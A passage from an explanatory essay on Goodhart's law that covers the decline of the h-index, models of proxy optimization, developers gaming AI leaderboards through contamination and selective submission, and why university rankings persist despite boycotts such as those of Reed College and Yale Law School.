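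For each year, Koltun and Hafner compared the ranking by h-index with the ranking by number of awards. They mainly measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of people and about 0 if they are unrelated. They also tested *h-frac*, a version of the h-index that divides each paper's citations equally among its authors. A paper with 3,000 citations and 3,000 authors then gives each author one citation instead of 3,000.

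| Correlation with awards | Earlier | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| h-index, physics (Scopus) | 0.34 (2010) | 0.00 |
| h-index, average of all fields and both databases | 0.27 (1989) | 0.16 |
| h-frac, average of all fields and both databases | 0.28 (1989) | 0.32 |

The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead. Its correlation with those awards fell from 0.32 for predictions made in 2004 to 0.24 for predictions made in 2014.

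Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. The highly cited physicists in their sample had an average of 121 co-authors per paper in 2004 and 952 in 2019. Some consortia put every member's name on every paper, so a member can collect hundreds of well-cited papers much faster than someone in a small group. When Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors, the h-index still declined strongly, so these consortia aren't the only cause.

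Goodhart's law may not explain why the h-index's correlation with awards in physics collapsed after 2010, even though the collapse came after the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the index in 2005. Experiments such as those at the Large Hadron Collider need thousands of people, and it would be odd to join one just to raise an h-index. The steadiness of h-frac is also evidence against one kind of gaming. If researchers had mainly been inflating their citations, by citing themselves or trading citations with friends, h-frac's correlation with awards should have declined too, because dividing the citations among authors wouldn't have removed the inflation.

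Gaming could still explain part of the growth in author lists outside the consortia. A researcher who adds a colleague's name as a favour loses nothing on the ordinary h-index, and the colleague gains. The data can't separate such favours from real collaboration. Either way, the h-index became less reliable for committees ranking researchers, because scores rose by different amounts for reasons that had little to do with quality.

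The figure of zero for physics also needs some care. Koltun and Hafner chose their researchers by total citations at the time of the study, which probably brought in many members of large consortia. A comparison among the most cited physicists also can't show whether the h-index still distinguishes them from other physicists. Awards are a proxy too. A Nobel Prize goes to at most three people, so most members of a successful consortium will never win one, however good their work. The study is strong evidence that the h-index and awards have become less correlated, but weaker evidence about how well either one reflects good research.

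### When pursuing a metric does harm

Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law is too strong if it means that every targeted measure becomes useless. In *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (University of Bonn, 2023), Braganza says that pressure on a measure doesn't necessarily make it useless. But a metric can rank everyone correctly and still do harm, because people may neglect whatever it leaves out.

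In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when the harm of optimizing a proxy outweighs the benefit. Neth starts from a 2020 model by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the goal depends on several features of the world, the metric depends on only some of them, and improving any feature uses up limited resources. Pushing the metric as high as possible then drives every omitted feature to its minimum, because cutting any feature still above its minimum would free resources to raise the metric further.

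Neth's numerical example has two features, x and y. The goal is x + y, and the metric is x. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. Let x be the quantity of a department's papers and y their significance. The table shows a department that gives up significance only when it has to.

| Stage | Quantity (the metric) | Significance | Value to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
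| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All spare resources go into quantity | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| The department gives up some significance | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Quantity is as high as possible | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the metric helps, because the department puts its spare resources to use. By the time quantity reaches 4, that gain is gone. Raising the metric by the last quarter of a point then lowers significance by two points. The best the department could do is 3.32 on each feature, for a total of 6.64.

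A worse department would have less to lose by pursuing quantity. If it started at 2 and 2, its total would be 4, and even the most extreme pursuit would raise that to 4.25.

Neth turns this into two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable outcome keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, in which case maximising the metric can't produce that outcome. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and letting it fall to the minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Maximising the metric then eventually does more harm than doing nothing. Both departments satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one that started at 3 and 3 satisfies Actual Balance.

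Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a different condition, which Neth criticises as both too weak and too strong. It guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and in the example significance cannot fall below zero. It also requires that there be no limit to how bad things can get, although a metric can do damage even when there is a limit.

Even a harmful metric may be better than the alternatives. Maximising quantity leaves the department 2.39 short of the best possible total. If judging significance properly would lower the total by more than that, for example because professors would have to spend months reading, the department would do better to maximise quantity, and better still to pursue quantity but stop early.

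Neth's results describe what happens when someone pushes a metric to its limit, but people usually stop before that. Pushing further takes effort, and many people care about the goal, which is why practices in Braganza's simulation settled some way short of serving only the metric. Neth suggests stopping when things start to get worse, even if nobody can measure exactly how much worse. A department with no rivals could follow that advice and stop at 3.58, but one that competes for funding on the number of papers would lose the money if it stopped there while its rivals went on to 4.

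## AI leaderboards: contamination, selective submission and convergence

Companies that develop language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, compete on published scores much as university departments do. Researchers have modeled this competition as formal games, and much of the data is public, so one can compare these games with what developers do.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. A *head-to-head leaderboard* ranks models by comparing their replies, without an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. On the usual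 scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%.

A high leaderboard rank seems to bring customers. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, matched Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models. Models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the traffic. Good models would attract users even without a leaderboard, so the figure doesn't show how much business the rank itself brings.

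### Training on the test

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on the benchmark's questions, which researchers call *contamination*. Contamination can also happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web, where people have posted many of the questions. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of French and English models and, in an appendix, treats contamination as a game.

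Each developer chooses a level of contamination, c, between 0 (no test data) and 1 (nothing else). Its payoff is

m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ,

where c̄ is the average level among its rivals and m is the value of being more contaminated than they are. The letter α stands for the harm to the model's other abilities, p(c) for the chance that someone detects the contamination, and β for the penalty if they do. The last term, γ, is a fixed cost that a developer avoids by keeping c at zero.

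The rivals' average lowers a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever the developer does, so it has no effect on the choice. If m is no larger than α, contamination never pays, and the only equilibrium is zero for everyone. If m is larger, a developer that contaminates adds test data until

βp′(c) = m − α,

where p′(c) is how fast the risk of detection rises. It goes ahead if the gain at that level covers γ. All the developers face the same calculation, so they all contaminate equally.

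For example, let m be 3, α be 1 and γ be 0.1, and let the chance of detection be c².

| Penalty (β) | Best positive level of c | Gain at that level, before the fixed cost | Equilibrium | Each developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | All choose 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | All choose 0.125 | −0.35 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | Nobody contaminates | 0 |

With a penalty of 5, nobody gets ahead, and each developer is 0.5 worse off than if none had contaminated. But a developer that alone stopped contaminating would get −0.6. As in Hennessy and Goodhart's model of inflated data, the waste settles at a fixed level rather than escalating. Heavier penalties reduce contamination gradually until the gain no longer covers the fixed cost, at which point contamination stops.

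Godey and colleagues think m probably exceeds α at present, because developers get more credit for well-known benchmarks than for how well their models write. They also expect the best level of contamination to be more than negligible, because nobody can reliably detect mild contamination. They didn't measure m, α or the risk of detection. They considered removing test questions from their own training data but decided against it, because the developers of the models they would be comparing theirs with hadn't done so thoroughly.

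They also trained some versions on test questions deliberately. The scores rose to competitive levels and the quality of the models' writing fell moderately, so both the gain and the harm in the game occur in practice. But even when test sets supplied three-quarters of the data in the final stage of training, the models did only somewhat better than comparable open ones. In the game, by contrast, each extra bit of test data is worth as much as the last.

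Accidental contamination may matter as much as deliberate contamination. Developers use automatic filters to select high-quality web text. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among almost 100,000 web documents and ran several of these filters on them. The filter used by OLMo 2's developers ranked every question from MMLU and from a school mathematics benchmark in the top 5%. A developer that uses this filter to keep only the top 5% of its text therefore makes leaked questions from these benchmarks about 20 times as common in the training data.

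About 24% of MMLU's questions appear word for word in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for the previous OLMo, which used a different filter. Some of these matches are false positives, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" appears all over the web. But a developer that picks the filter that gives the best scores may unintentionally increase contamination, much as laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's simulation became careless without cheating.

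### Passing the next model

A developer that keeps every test question out of its training data can still train on questions of the same type. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyses this practice, known as training on the test task, as a game. Each language model has an underlying capability, developers can spend resources to raise its score, and the reward depends only on rank.

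Suppose model A would score 80 and model B 79 without special training. Each extra point costs 1, and first place is worth 5 more than second. B's developer gains by adding slightly more than one point to pass A, and A's developer then gains by adding enough to retake the lead. This continues until A reaches 84, when B's developer would have to spend more than 5 to pass it and so does better to spend nothing. With B back at 79, A's developer has no reason to pay for its four extra points, but if A returns to 80, B's developer can profitably pass it again.

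Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the training needed to pass the next model costs less than the higher place is worth. No equilibrium then exists in which each developer settles on a fixed amount of training, although there may be one in which developers choose the amount at random. If passing costs too much at every rank, nobody trains for the test and the ranking is correct. The contamination game reaches an equilibrium because each bit of extra score brings the same reward. Here a tiny lead brings the whole reward for the higher place, so some developer nearly always has a reason to change how much it trains.

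They recommend a procedure called *tune-before-test*, in which the organiser gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's type of question before scoring it, so that further training of that kind has little effect. They tested the idea on five sizes of Qwen2.5, using a benchmark of questions about what a pronoun refers to. Without the procedure, 18 extra training steps would have been enough to change the ranking. After every model had received 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken 384,668.

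The larger number comes from extending curves far beyond the experiment's 3,000 steps, so it is only a rough guide. The largest of the five models was also 28 times the size of the smallest, whereas rivals at the top of a leaderboard may be much closer in ability. And the organiser has to be able to train the models, which a company that keeps its model private might not allow.

### The best of 27

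Developers can also raise a score by submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the best result. If the variants are equally good, their scores differ only by luck. The table shows the expected gap between the best score and the average when luck follows a bell curve.

| Variants tested | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead if the standard deviation is 5 points | Lead if it is 20 points |
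|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 31 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 40 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 45 |

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that large developers were doing this on Chatbot Arena. They combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. In a sample collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested. They found none from academic laboratories and concluded that LMArena had made only some developers aware that they could test privately.

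LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes this. It states that LMArena published its testing rules in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many variants as the system can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, as several of the study's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena says it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year. Even with equal access, a small laboratory would benefit less because it may have only one or two variants to submit.

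The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation but describe its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the gain depends entirely on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had chosen. The objection is sound. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points.

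LMArena estimated that keeping the best of 50 variants, with 3,000 votes each, would add 11 points through luck. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) later estimated about 10 points for 27 variants with 3,464 votes each, a typical number of votes for a newly listed model. Both estimates imply a standard deviation of about 5 points. With about 160 votes per model, Messing's estimate rises to 45 points. LMArena therefore seems to be right that luck adds little to a score once a model has thousands of votes.

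A small difference in score can move a model several places on a leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places from that noise.

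The advantage fades as new votes arrive. If a model has 10 points of luck after 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes will on average cut this to 5 points, and 27,000 new votes will cut it to 1. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This would warn careful readers, though a company may get most of its publicity in the first few days.

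When the variants differ, testing them helps the developer find the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, and it is one if voters' preferences, which are still a proxy, are a good guide to usefulness. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena requests. With the most Arena data, their win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that scores from human voters would rise as much.

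In an earlier reply, LMArena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a technology blogger, thought this missed the main point, since a company can look at the private scores before deciding which model to release.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes a way to remove the advantage. Each developer ranks its own variants, and no variant can receive a higher score than one its developer placed above it. If the developer has to rank them before seeing any votes, its best score is that of the variant it placed first, so submitting extra copies doesn't give it more chances at a high score. A developer might still misreport its ranking, for instance to stop one variant's unlucky score from limiting another that it hopes will win in a different category.

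Even if every developer submitted only one model, luck would still tend to inflate the winner's score, because the top scorer has usually been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calculates that halving the expected exaggeration takes about four times as many test questions, and advises companies to allow for the exaggeration when choosing a model. If every developer tested 27 equally good variants, all their scores would rise by similar amounts, so testing many variants distorts the ranking most when only some developers can do it.

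### How many tests it takes

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tests, which should make them harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many of the tests a developer would have to train on to reach first place. It treats the leaderboard as an election in which the tests are voters and the language models are candidates, so training on a test is like bribing a voter to put one candidate first.

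The number of tests a model must be trained on to take the lead depends on how the leaderboard combines the results. Suppose it averages 20 tests, each scored out of 100, and the leader averages 65 while another model scores 60 on every test. The second model is 100 points behind in total. Training on one test can add up to 40 points, so training on three can be enough to overtake the leader.

Suppose the leaderboard instead uses the average *win rate*, the share of rivals a model beats on each test. The same model might beat 75% of its rivals on every test, while the leader beats 95%. It trails by 20 percentage points on each of the 20 tests, or 400 in total. A perfect score on one test counts no more than a narrow first place and adds only 25 points, so the model needs perfect scores on about 16 tests to catch up.

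Gordienko and colleagues did this calculation for each of 22 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, and for each of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The table shows the number the median model needed.

| How the leaderboard ranks models | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
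| First place goes to a model that at least equals each rival on half the tests | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A model already near the top needs to train on far fewer subjects to come first, and its developer has the most to gain. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could come first by average score after training on five subjects or fewer, and one of them was already first. When models are ranked by average win rate, only the existing leader could come first this way.

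They also prove that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under win rate, so no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software found exact answers for both of these leaderboards.

The calculations assume that training on a test produces a perfect score and does no harm elsewhere. Godey and colleagues' deliberately contaminated models fell well short of that, so a real developer would probably need to train on more tests than the table suggests. Win rates also depend on which other models are listed, so adding one can change the order of two existing models. Partly for this reason, HELM, a benchmark suite that had long used win rates, chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025.

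### Do competitors become alike?

Developers who all pursue the same score might make much the same product. Raman and colleagues examine this possibility with a game and Arena data. In the game, each developer divides its investment among several skills and tries to win as many comparisons as possible. If the developers are all equally good at improving each skill, the game has an equilibrium in which they make identical models.

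Models can stay different when their developers have different strengths. In one example, two skills count equally, and one developer gets four times as much from investing in the first skill as its rival does, while the reverse is true of the second. In one equilibrium, each invests only in its own strength. Another unit of investment there would raise its win rate by about 5.6 percentage points, which just covers the cost, while a unit in its weakness would add only 2.8. But a shared metric can also make dissimilar developers' models more alike. In another example, one skill counts for 65% of the result, and two developers with very different methods end up with almost the same balance of skills.

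The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The scores at the top moved much closer together.

| Gap in Arena score | Change from July 2024 to September 2026 |
|---|---|
| First to 10th place | −53% |
| First to 20th place | −61% |
| First to 50th place | −66% |

The number of different developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4 times, so the pattern did not come only from a few companies releasing more models. When a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next leading model gained 4.8 points more in that category. Noise explains some of this, because a model with an unluckily low score looks further behind than it is, and its successor then seems to improve more. Raman and colleagues still found the effect after correcting for the noise.

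The models did not become interchangeable. Raman and colleagues compared each developer's score in eight categories with the score predicted from its overall strength and the category's difficulty. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer scored above the prediction in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Cohere, for example, was consistently better at creative writing than its overall score suggested. If scores had fallen above or below the prediction at random each quarter, almost no combination would have been so consistent. That comparison slightly overstates the evidence, because a developer may keep the same leading model for several quarters. The differences between categories also grew at first and then shrank, so the models may still become more alike.

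Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show that the leaderboard caused any of this. Every developer in the data was on the leaderboard, so there is no comparison group. Developers also read the same research, hire from one another and buy similar chips, all of which could make their models more alike. Part of the narrowing might also come from the voters. If most of their requests have become easy for all the leading models, votes between those models will split more evenly and the gaps will shrink, even if the models still differ on harder work. It would be better evidence if a leaderboard changed how much each skill counted and developers then shifted their investment to match.

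Whatever the cause, closer scores make each point more valuable. When the gap between first and tenth place halves, a 10-point gain moves a model past roughly twice as many rivals. Passing the next model also takes less effort, which in Chen and colleagues' game gives developers more reason to train for the test.

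## Why a metric survives when most participants think it poor

A university that thinks a ranking is poor can stop sending it data, but few do, and many that stay say they dislike it. In Braganza's simulation, only working practices lock in. A metric can lock in too, because each university would lose out if it left while the others stayed.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

Suppose each university that stays in a ranking loses 4 units of value to effort that only improves the metric. A university that leaves avoids that loss but loses 10 units multiplied by the share of universities that stay, because applicants wonder what is wrong with a university missing from a list that nearly everyone else is on. It loses 10 units if all the others stay, but only 3 if 30% stay. A university is therefore better off staying as long as more than 40% stay.

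This is a coordination game, like the one hockey players face when they fear ridicule. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both equilibria, but each university loses 4 in the first and nothing in the second. If 10 out of 100 universities left together, they would lose 9 each and regret it. But if 61 left together, they would lose 3.9 each, and the other 39 would want to follow. Nobody would have to enforce the exit, since no university would gain by going back.

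Now suppose applicants who avoid the missing universities go to the listed ones instead, so the stayers gain whatever the leavers lose. If 70 universities stay and 30 leave, each leaver loses 7, for a total of 210, and each stayer gains 3.

| Share of universities that stay | Payoff from leaving | Payoff from staying, if nobody gains from departures | Payoff from staying, if stayers gain what leavers lose |
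|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −10 | −4 | −4 |
| 70% | −7 | −4 | −1 |
| 40% | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| 10% | −1 | −4 | 5 |
| Close to 0% | 0 | −4 | 6 |

In the last column, a university does better by 6 if it stays than if it leaves, whatever the others do. All the universities would still be better off if they all left, but the first to go back would gain 6, and the rest would follow. The choice has become a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to leave will hold only if the penalty for breaking it is more than 6.

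In intermediate cases, stayers pick up only a fraction of what leavers lose. A university that goes back alone then gains 10 times that fraction and loses 4, so an agreed exit holds without enforcement as long as the fraction is below 40%.

Competition for a fixed number of students looks more like the prisoner's dilemma, because a student who rules out an unlisted college will usually enrol at another one. Positions in a ranking work the same way. When one university falls from 20th to 60th, forty others move up a place. The coordination game fits better when the loss is mostly embarrassment or suspicion, which doesn't benefit the other universities. Most rankings probably involve some of each.

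Both games assume that a university that leaves can stop trying to score well on the metric. This is often false, because the ranking body may keep ranking it.

### The typewriter dispute

Economists have argued about this kind of persistence since 1985, when the economic historian Paul David published *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The QWERTY keyboard layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriter makers were trying to stop the type bars from jamming. Later machines didn't have that problem, but by then typists had learned the layout. Employers bought the machines that typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to it became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days.

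W. Brian Arthur gave the general theory in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). A product has *increasing returns* if it becomes more valuable to the next user as more people choose it. Suppose applicants arrive one at a time and each chooses one of two college guides, A or B. Half prefer A by 3.5 points and half prefer B by 3.5, but each earlier reader adds a point to a guide's value because more people will recognise its results. At first, each applicant picks the guide she prefers. If A happens to get four readers ahead, even someone who prefers B does better with A, and so does everyone after her. After another hundred readers, B would have to improve by more than 100 points to attract anyone. Arthur showed that early chance events can determine which product wins, and that the winner needn't be the one that would have served people best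 in the long run.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that this happens often. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they argued that the Navy study was badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. A government study in 1956 had found no good case for retraining typists on his keyboard. Their more general objection, developed in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), is that an old standard is inefficient only if the improvement from replacing it is worth more than the cost of switching. If it is worth a lot more, somebody should be able to make money by organising the switch.

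In the exit game, each university saves 4 if they all leave the ranking. If organising the move would cost each of them 5, they are right to stay, even if they dislike the ranking. If it would cost each of them 1, a hundred universities together forgo a net gain of 300, and Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why no one has found a way to collect some of it.

The objection can be answered fairly well for rankings. A company with a better keyboard could lend machines to typing schools and earn the money back later, but nobody owns the absence of a ranking, so nobody could profit from such an investment. A university association could organise an exit, though in the prisoner's dilemma it would also have to punish members who went back. The objection still has some force because applicants also read these lists and may be worse off without them, so a metric could be worth keeping even if most participants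 think it poor.

### Who wants the ranking to continue

In Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), the legal writer David Lat recalls that about 30 years ago he chose the highest-ranked law school that admitted him. He now thinks students should consider other things too, but he advises them not to ignore the ranking, because judges and partners still consider it when hiring clerks and associates. Even an applicant who thinks the ranking is nonsense has that reason to use it. Derek Muller, a Notre Dame law professor who studies the rankings, told Lat that they give "a rough sense of where schools stand", even if a particular school's place is open to dispute.

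The Rockefeller Institute's *College Rankings* cites several studies in which colleges received more applications after their rank rose. Those extra applications matter more to a university than whether the applicants were right to trust the ranking.

Ranking bodies have financial reasons to keep publishing rankings. Times Higher Education (THE), which publishes one of the main world rankings, has a clear conflict of interest because it also sells universities consultancy, data, advertising and help with recruiting students. Sioux McKenna, a professor of higher education at Rhodes University in South Africa, argues in allAfrica's *University Ranking Systems Are Being Rejected. African Institutions Should Take Note* that the industry earns most of its revenue by reselling data that universities provide for free. McKenna is a critic of the industry and cites no financial accounts for this claim.

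A business like that has good reason to repair its ranking when people stop trusting it. According to Times Higher Education's *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026), the 2028 edition will cap self-citations to protect the ranking from manipulation. Such repairs may well improve a metric, and they also make it harder to get rid of. But a ranking can also survive low participation. U.S. News continued to ask college administrators to rate other colleges even as the share who replied fell from 68% in 1989 to 30.8% in 2023, according to Kelchen's *Making Sense of Changes to the U.S. News Rankings Methodology* (2023).

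Universities that do well in a ranking have less reason to complain about it, and those that do badly may still publicize their results. *How Colleges Spin Rankings Outcomes* (Moody, 2026) describes the many press releases that colleges, including some that had slipped, sent journalists to celebrate their positions after U.S. News published its 2026 results. A president who thinks the ranking is worthless can still gain applicants by announcing a good result. When hundreds of presidents do this, applicants have more reason to think the ranking matters.

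Participants that do well on a metric can also leave it more safely. Inside Higher Ed reported that Colorado College had ranked between 25th and 29th for a decade when it withdrew from U.S. News, and that its president expected it to drop in the rankings. A college that applicants already know can probably survive a drop better than one they find only by scrolling down the list.

### Why good papers go where good papers went

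Researchers complain about journal prestige too, but still send their best work to the same few journals. The usual explanation is that a journal's prestige attracts good researchers, whose papers then keep it prestigious. If that were the whole explanation, almost any journal could have ended up at the top, and researchers could in principle all move to another one.

Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) model this circle in *The Publication Choice Problem* and get a different answer. In their model, a journal's prestige is the average standing of its authors, weighted by how many papers each has there. Researchers look at each journal's current prestige and divide a fixed amount of time among the journals, and their choices determine prestige in the next round. Papers in selective journals take more time, and the extra time is proportionally greater for weaker researchers.

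Suppose there are equal numbers of strong researchers, with a standing of 3, and weak ones, with a standing of 1. A researcher who publishes *a* papers in a journal of prestige *v* gets √*a* × *v*² from them. Publishing a paper in an open journal takes any researcher 1 unit of time, while publishing one in a selective journal takes a strong researcher 2 units and a weak one 4. By historical accident, the open journal starts with far more prestige.

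| Round | Prestige of the open journal | Prestige of the selective journal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 1.81 | 2.47 |

The selective journal takes the lead in prestige after one round. Few researchers submit to it at first, but most of the papers it gets come from strong researchers, because a paper there takes weak ones so much effort. After three rounds the numbers have almost stopped changing, and any other starting values would have led to the same result. If a paper in the selective journal took everyone 2 units, both journals would settle at a prestige of 2.

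Wang and colleagues prove that only one equilibrium exists with two types of researcher and one journal that is equally easy for both to get into. They suspect the same is true with more types. They ran a simulation from 50 random sets of prestige values, and every run reached the equilibrium within seven rounds. On this account, prestige sustains itself because of selectivity, and history matters very little, so a campaign to move everyone to a new journal would fail unless the new journal was just as hard for weak researchers to get into.

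The model may understate the role of history, though, because it holds each journal's selectivity fixed. A real journal can reject most submissions only because it receives so many, and it receives them partly because of its prestige. If its authors left, it would have to accept a larger share of the remaining submissions or publish fewer papers. Wang and colleagues also mention an earlier model of economics journals, by Ductor and colleagues, in which researchers choose between a general journal and specialist ones. That model has several equilibria, so a field could get stuck in a poor one.

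Committees also have a reason to keep counting papers in the top journal. In the model by Wang and colleagues, stronger researchers always publish more there than weaker ones, though they may publish fewer papers in total. A committee that wants to identify strong researchers would therefore lose information if it ignored where they had published, even if it thought the journals were badly run.

### Reed College

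When a university actually leaves a ranking, what it loses depends a lot on how the ranking body treats institutions that send no data.

| Ranking | Treatment of an institution that sends no data |
|---|---|
| U.S. News, colleges | Ranks it, using other sources or older figures |
| U.S. News, law schools | Ranks it from public data, but ignores its ratings of other schools |
| U.S. News, medical schools (2024) | Lists it as unranked |
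| THE World University Rankings | Leaves it out |
| QS and Shanghai | Rank it anyway |

Reed College, a small liberal arts college in Oregon, stopped taking part in the U.S. News ranking in 1995 after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that many colleges were manipulating or inventing their figures. U.S. News kept ranking it. The next year, according to Reed's own *College Rankings*, the magazine gave it the lowest possible score in several areas and put it in the bottom tier. Reed ranked 9th in 1983 and 93rd in 2015, although over the same period its graduation rate rose from 53% to 79% and the share of applicants it admitted fell from 92% to 39%. Other colleges were also improving and the formula kept changing, so the fall in rank is a poor measure of any penalty for leaving.

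Three Reed students, Bailee Cruger, Huaying Qiu and Wenxin Du, built statistical models that reproduced the U.S. News ranking from data that colleges must report to the government, then used them to estimate where Reed belonged. They estimated 38th for 2019, when U.S. News ranked Reed 90th, and 37th for 2009, when it ranked Reed 54th (Lydgate, 2019, *Students Find Glaring Discrepancy in US News Rankings*).

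Lydgate, who wrote for Reed's magazine, concludes that U.S. News punishes colleges that refuse to take part to deter others from refusing. But the students' paper, *A True Lie about Reed College*, found no general tendency to rank non-reporting colleges too low. Reed was the only one whose rank was significantly too low in both years.

St. John's College in Annapolis, which had also refused for years, returned the survey and rose from 123rd to 56th in one year. Lydgate (2014), in *College Rankings Don't Add Up*, suspected that U.S. News had been using estimates for St. John's that were much too low. That seems likely, since a college can't change enough in a year to gain 67 places. Low estimates would also explain Reed's position, whether or not anyone meant them as a punishment.

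A handful of other colleges left the ranking at about the same time as Reed, and most later went back. Reed accepts that thousands of promising applicants may cross it off their lists each year because of its rank. Those applicants go to other colleges, so this looks more like the prisoner's dilemma than the coordination game, and one would expect most colleges that leave to go back. Reed probably survived outside the ranking partly because it had plenty of applicants, and the ones it wanted may have been unusually willing to ignore rank.

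### Yale Law School and the boycott of 2022

Yale Law School had been first in every U.S. News law ranking when it withdrew in November 2022. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report Rankings*, its dean, Gerken (2022), objected that the formula effectively counted graduates on Yale's own public-interest fellowships as unemployed and ignored programmes that pay off the loans of graduates in low-paid public service. Gerken thought it "entirely understandable" that other schools felt they had to go along with the ranking, because applicants, employers and alumni take it seriously.

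Harvard Law School left the same day, and others soon followed. By the next edition, 62 law schools, close to a third of the total, had refused to send data. U.S. News could still rank them all because the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, makes them publish their admissions figures, scholarships and much else, as Yale Daily News' *U.S. News rankings to be modified, Yale Law doubles down on withdrawal* explains. These disclosure rules were meant to help applicants, but they also made it much harder for schools to leave the rankings.

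The schools that boycotted the rankings fell slightly, on average, in both peer ratings and rank. U.S. News discarded their ratings of other schools. Many of the boycotters were prestigious and may have rated one another highly, so this could lower their own scores. According to TaxProf Blog, their average rating from other law schools fell by 0.043 on a five-point scale, while the average for schools that still took part fell by less than 0.01. Yale's rating fell from 4.6 to 4.4. The boycotters also fell by an average of 1.46 places in the rankings, while participating schools rose by an average of 2.03. The consultant Mike Spivey, who calculated the average changes in rank, warned against drawing conclusions about cause. U.S. News had changed its formula at the same time, and the four biggest falls were all at schools that had taken part.

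Any damage to Yale's reputation seems to have been temporary. In the 2026 edition, its rating was back up to 4.7, according to TaxProf Blog (2026).

The boycott led to some changes. U.S. News cut the weight of ratings by other law schools from 25% to 12.5% and gave more weight to results such as employment. It also agreed to give full weight to certain fellowships and to graduates who went on to further study, though it said it needed more time on loan forgiveness and need-based aid (2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott*). Yale's dean said that seeing how U.S. News made its decisions had only confirmed the choice to leave. The new formula also let U.S. News calculate the ranking without the schools' cooperation.

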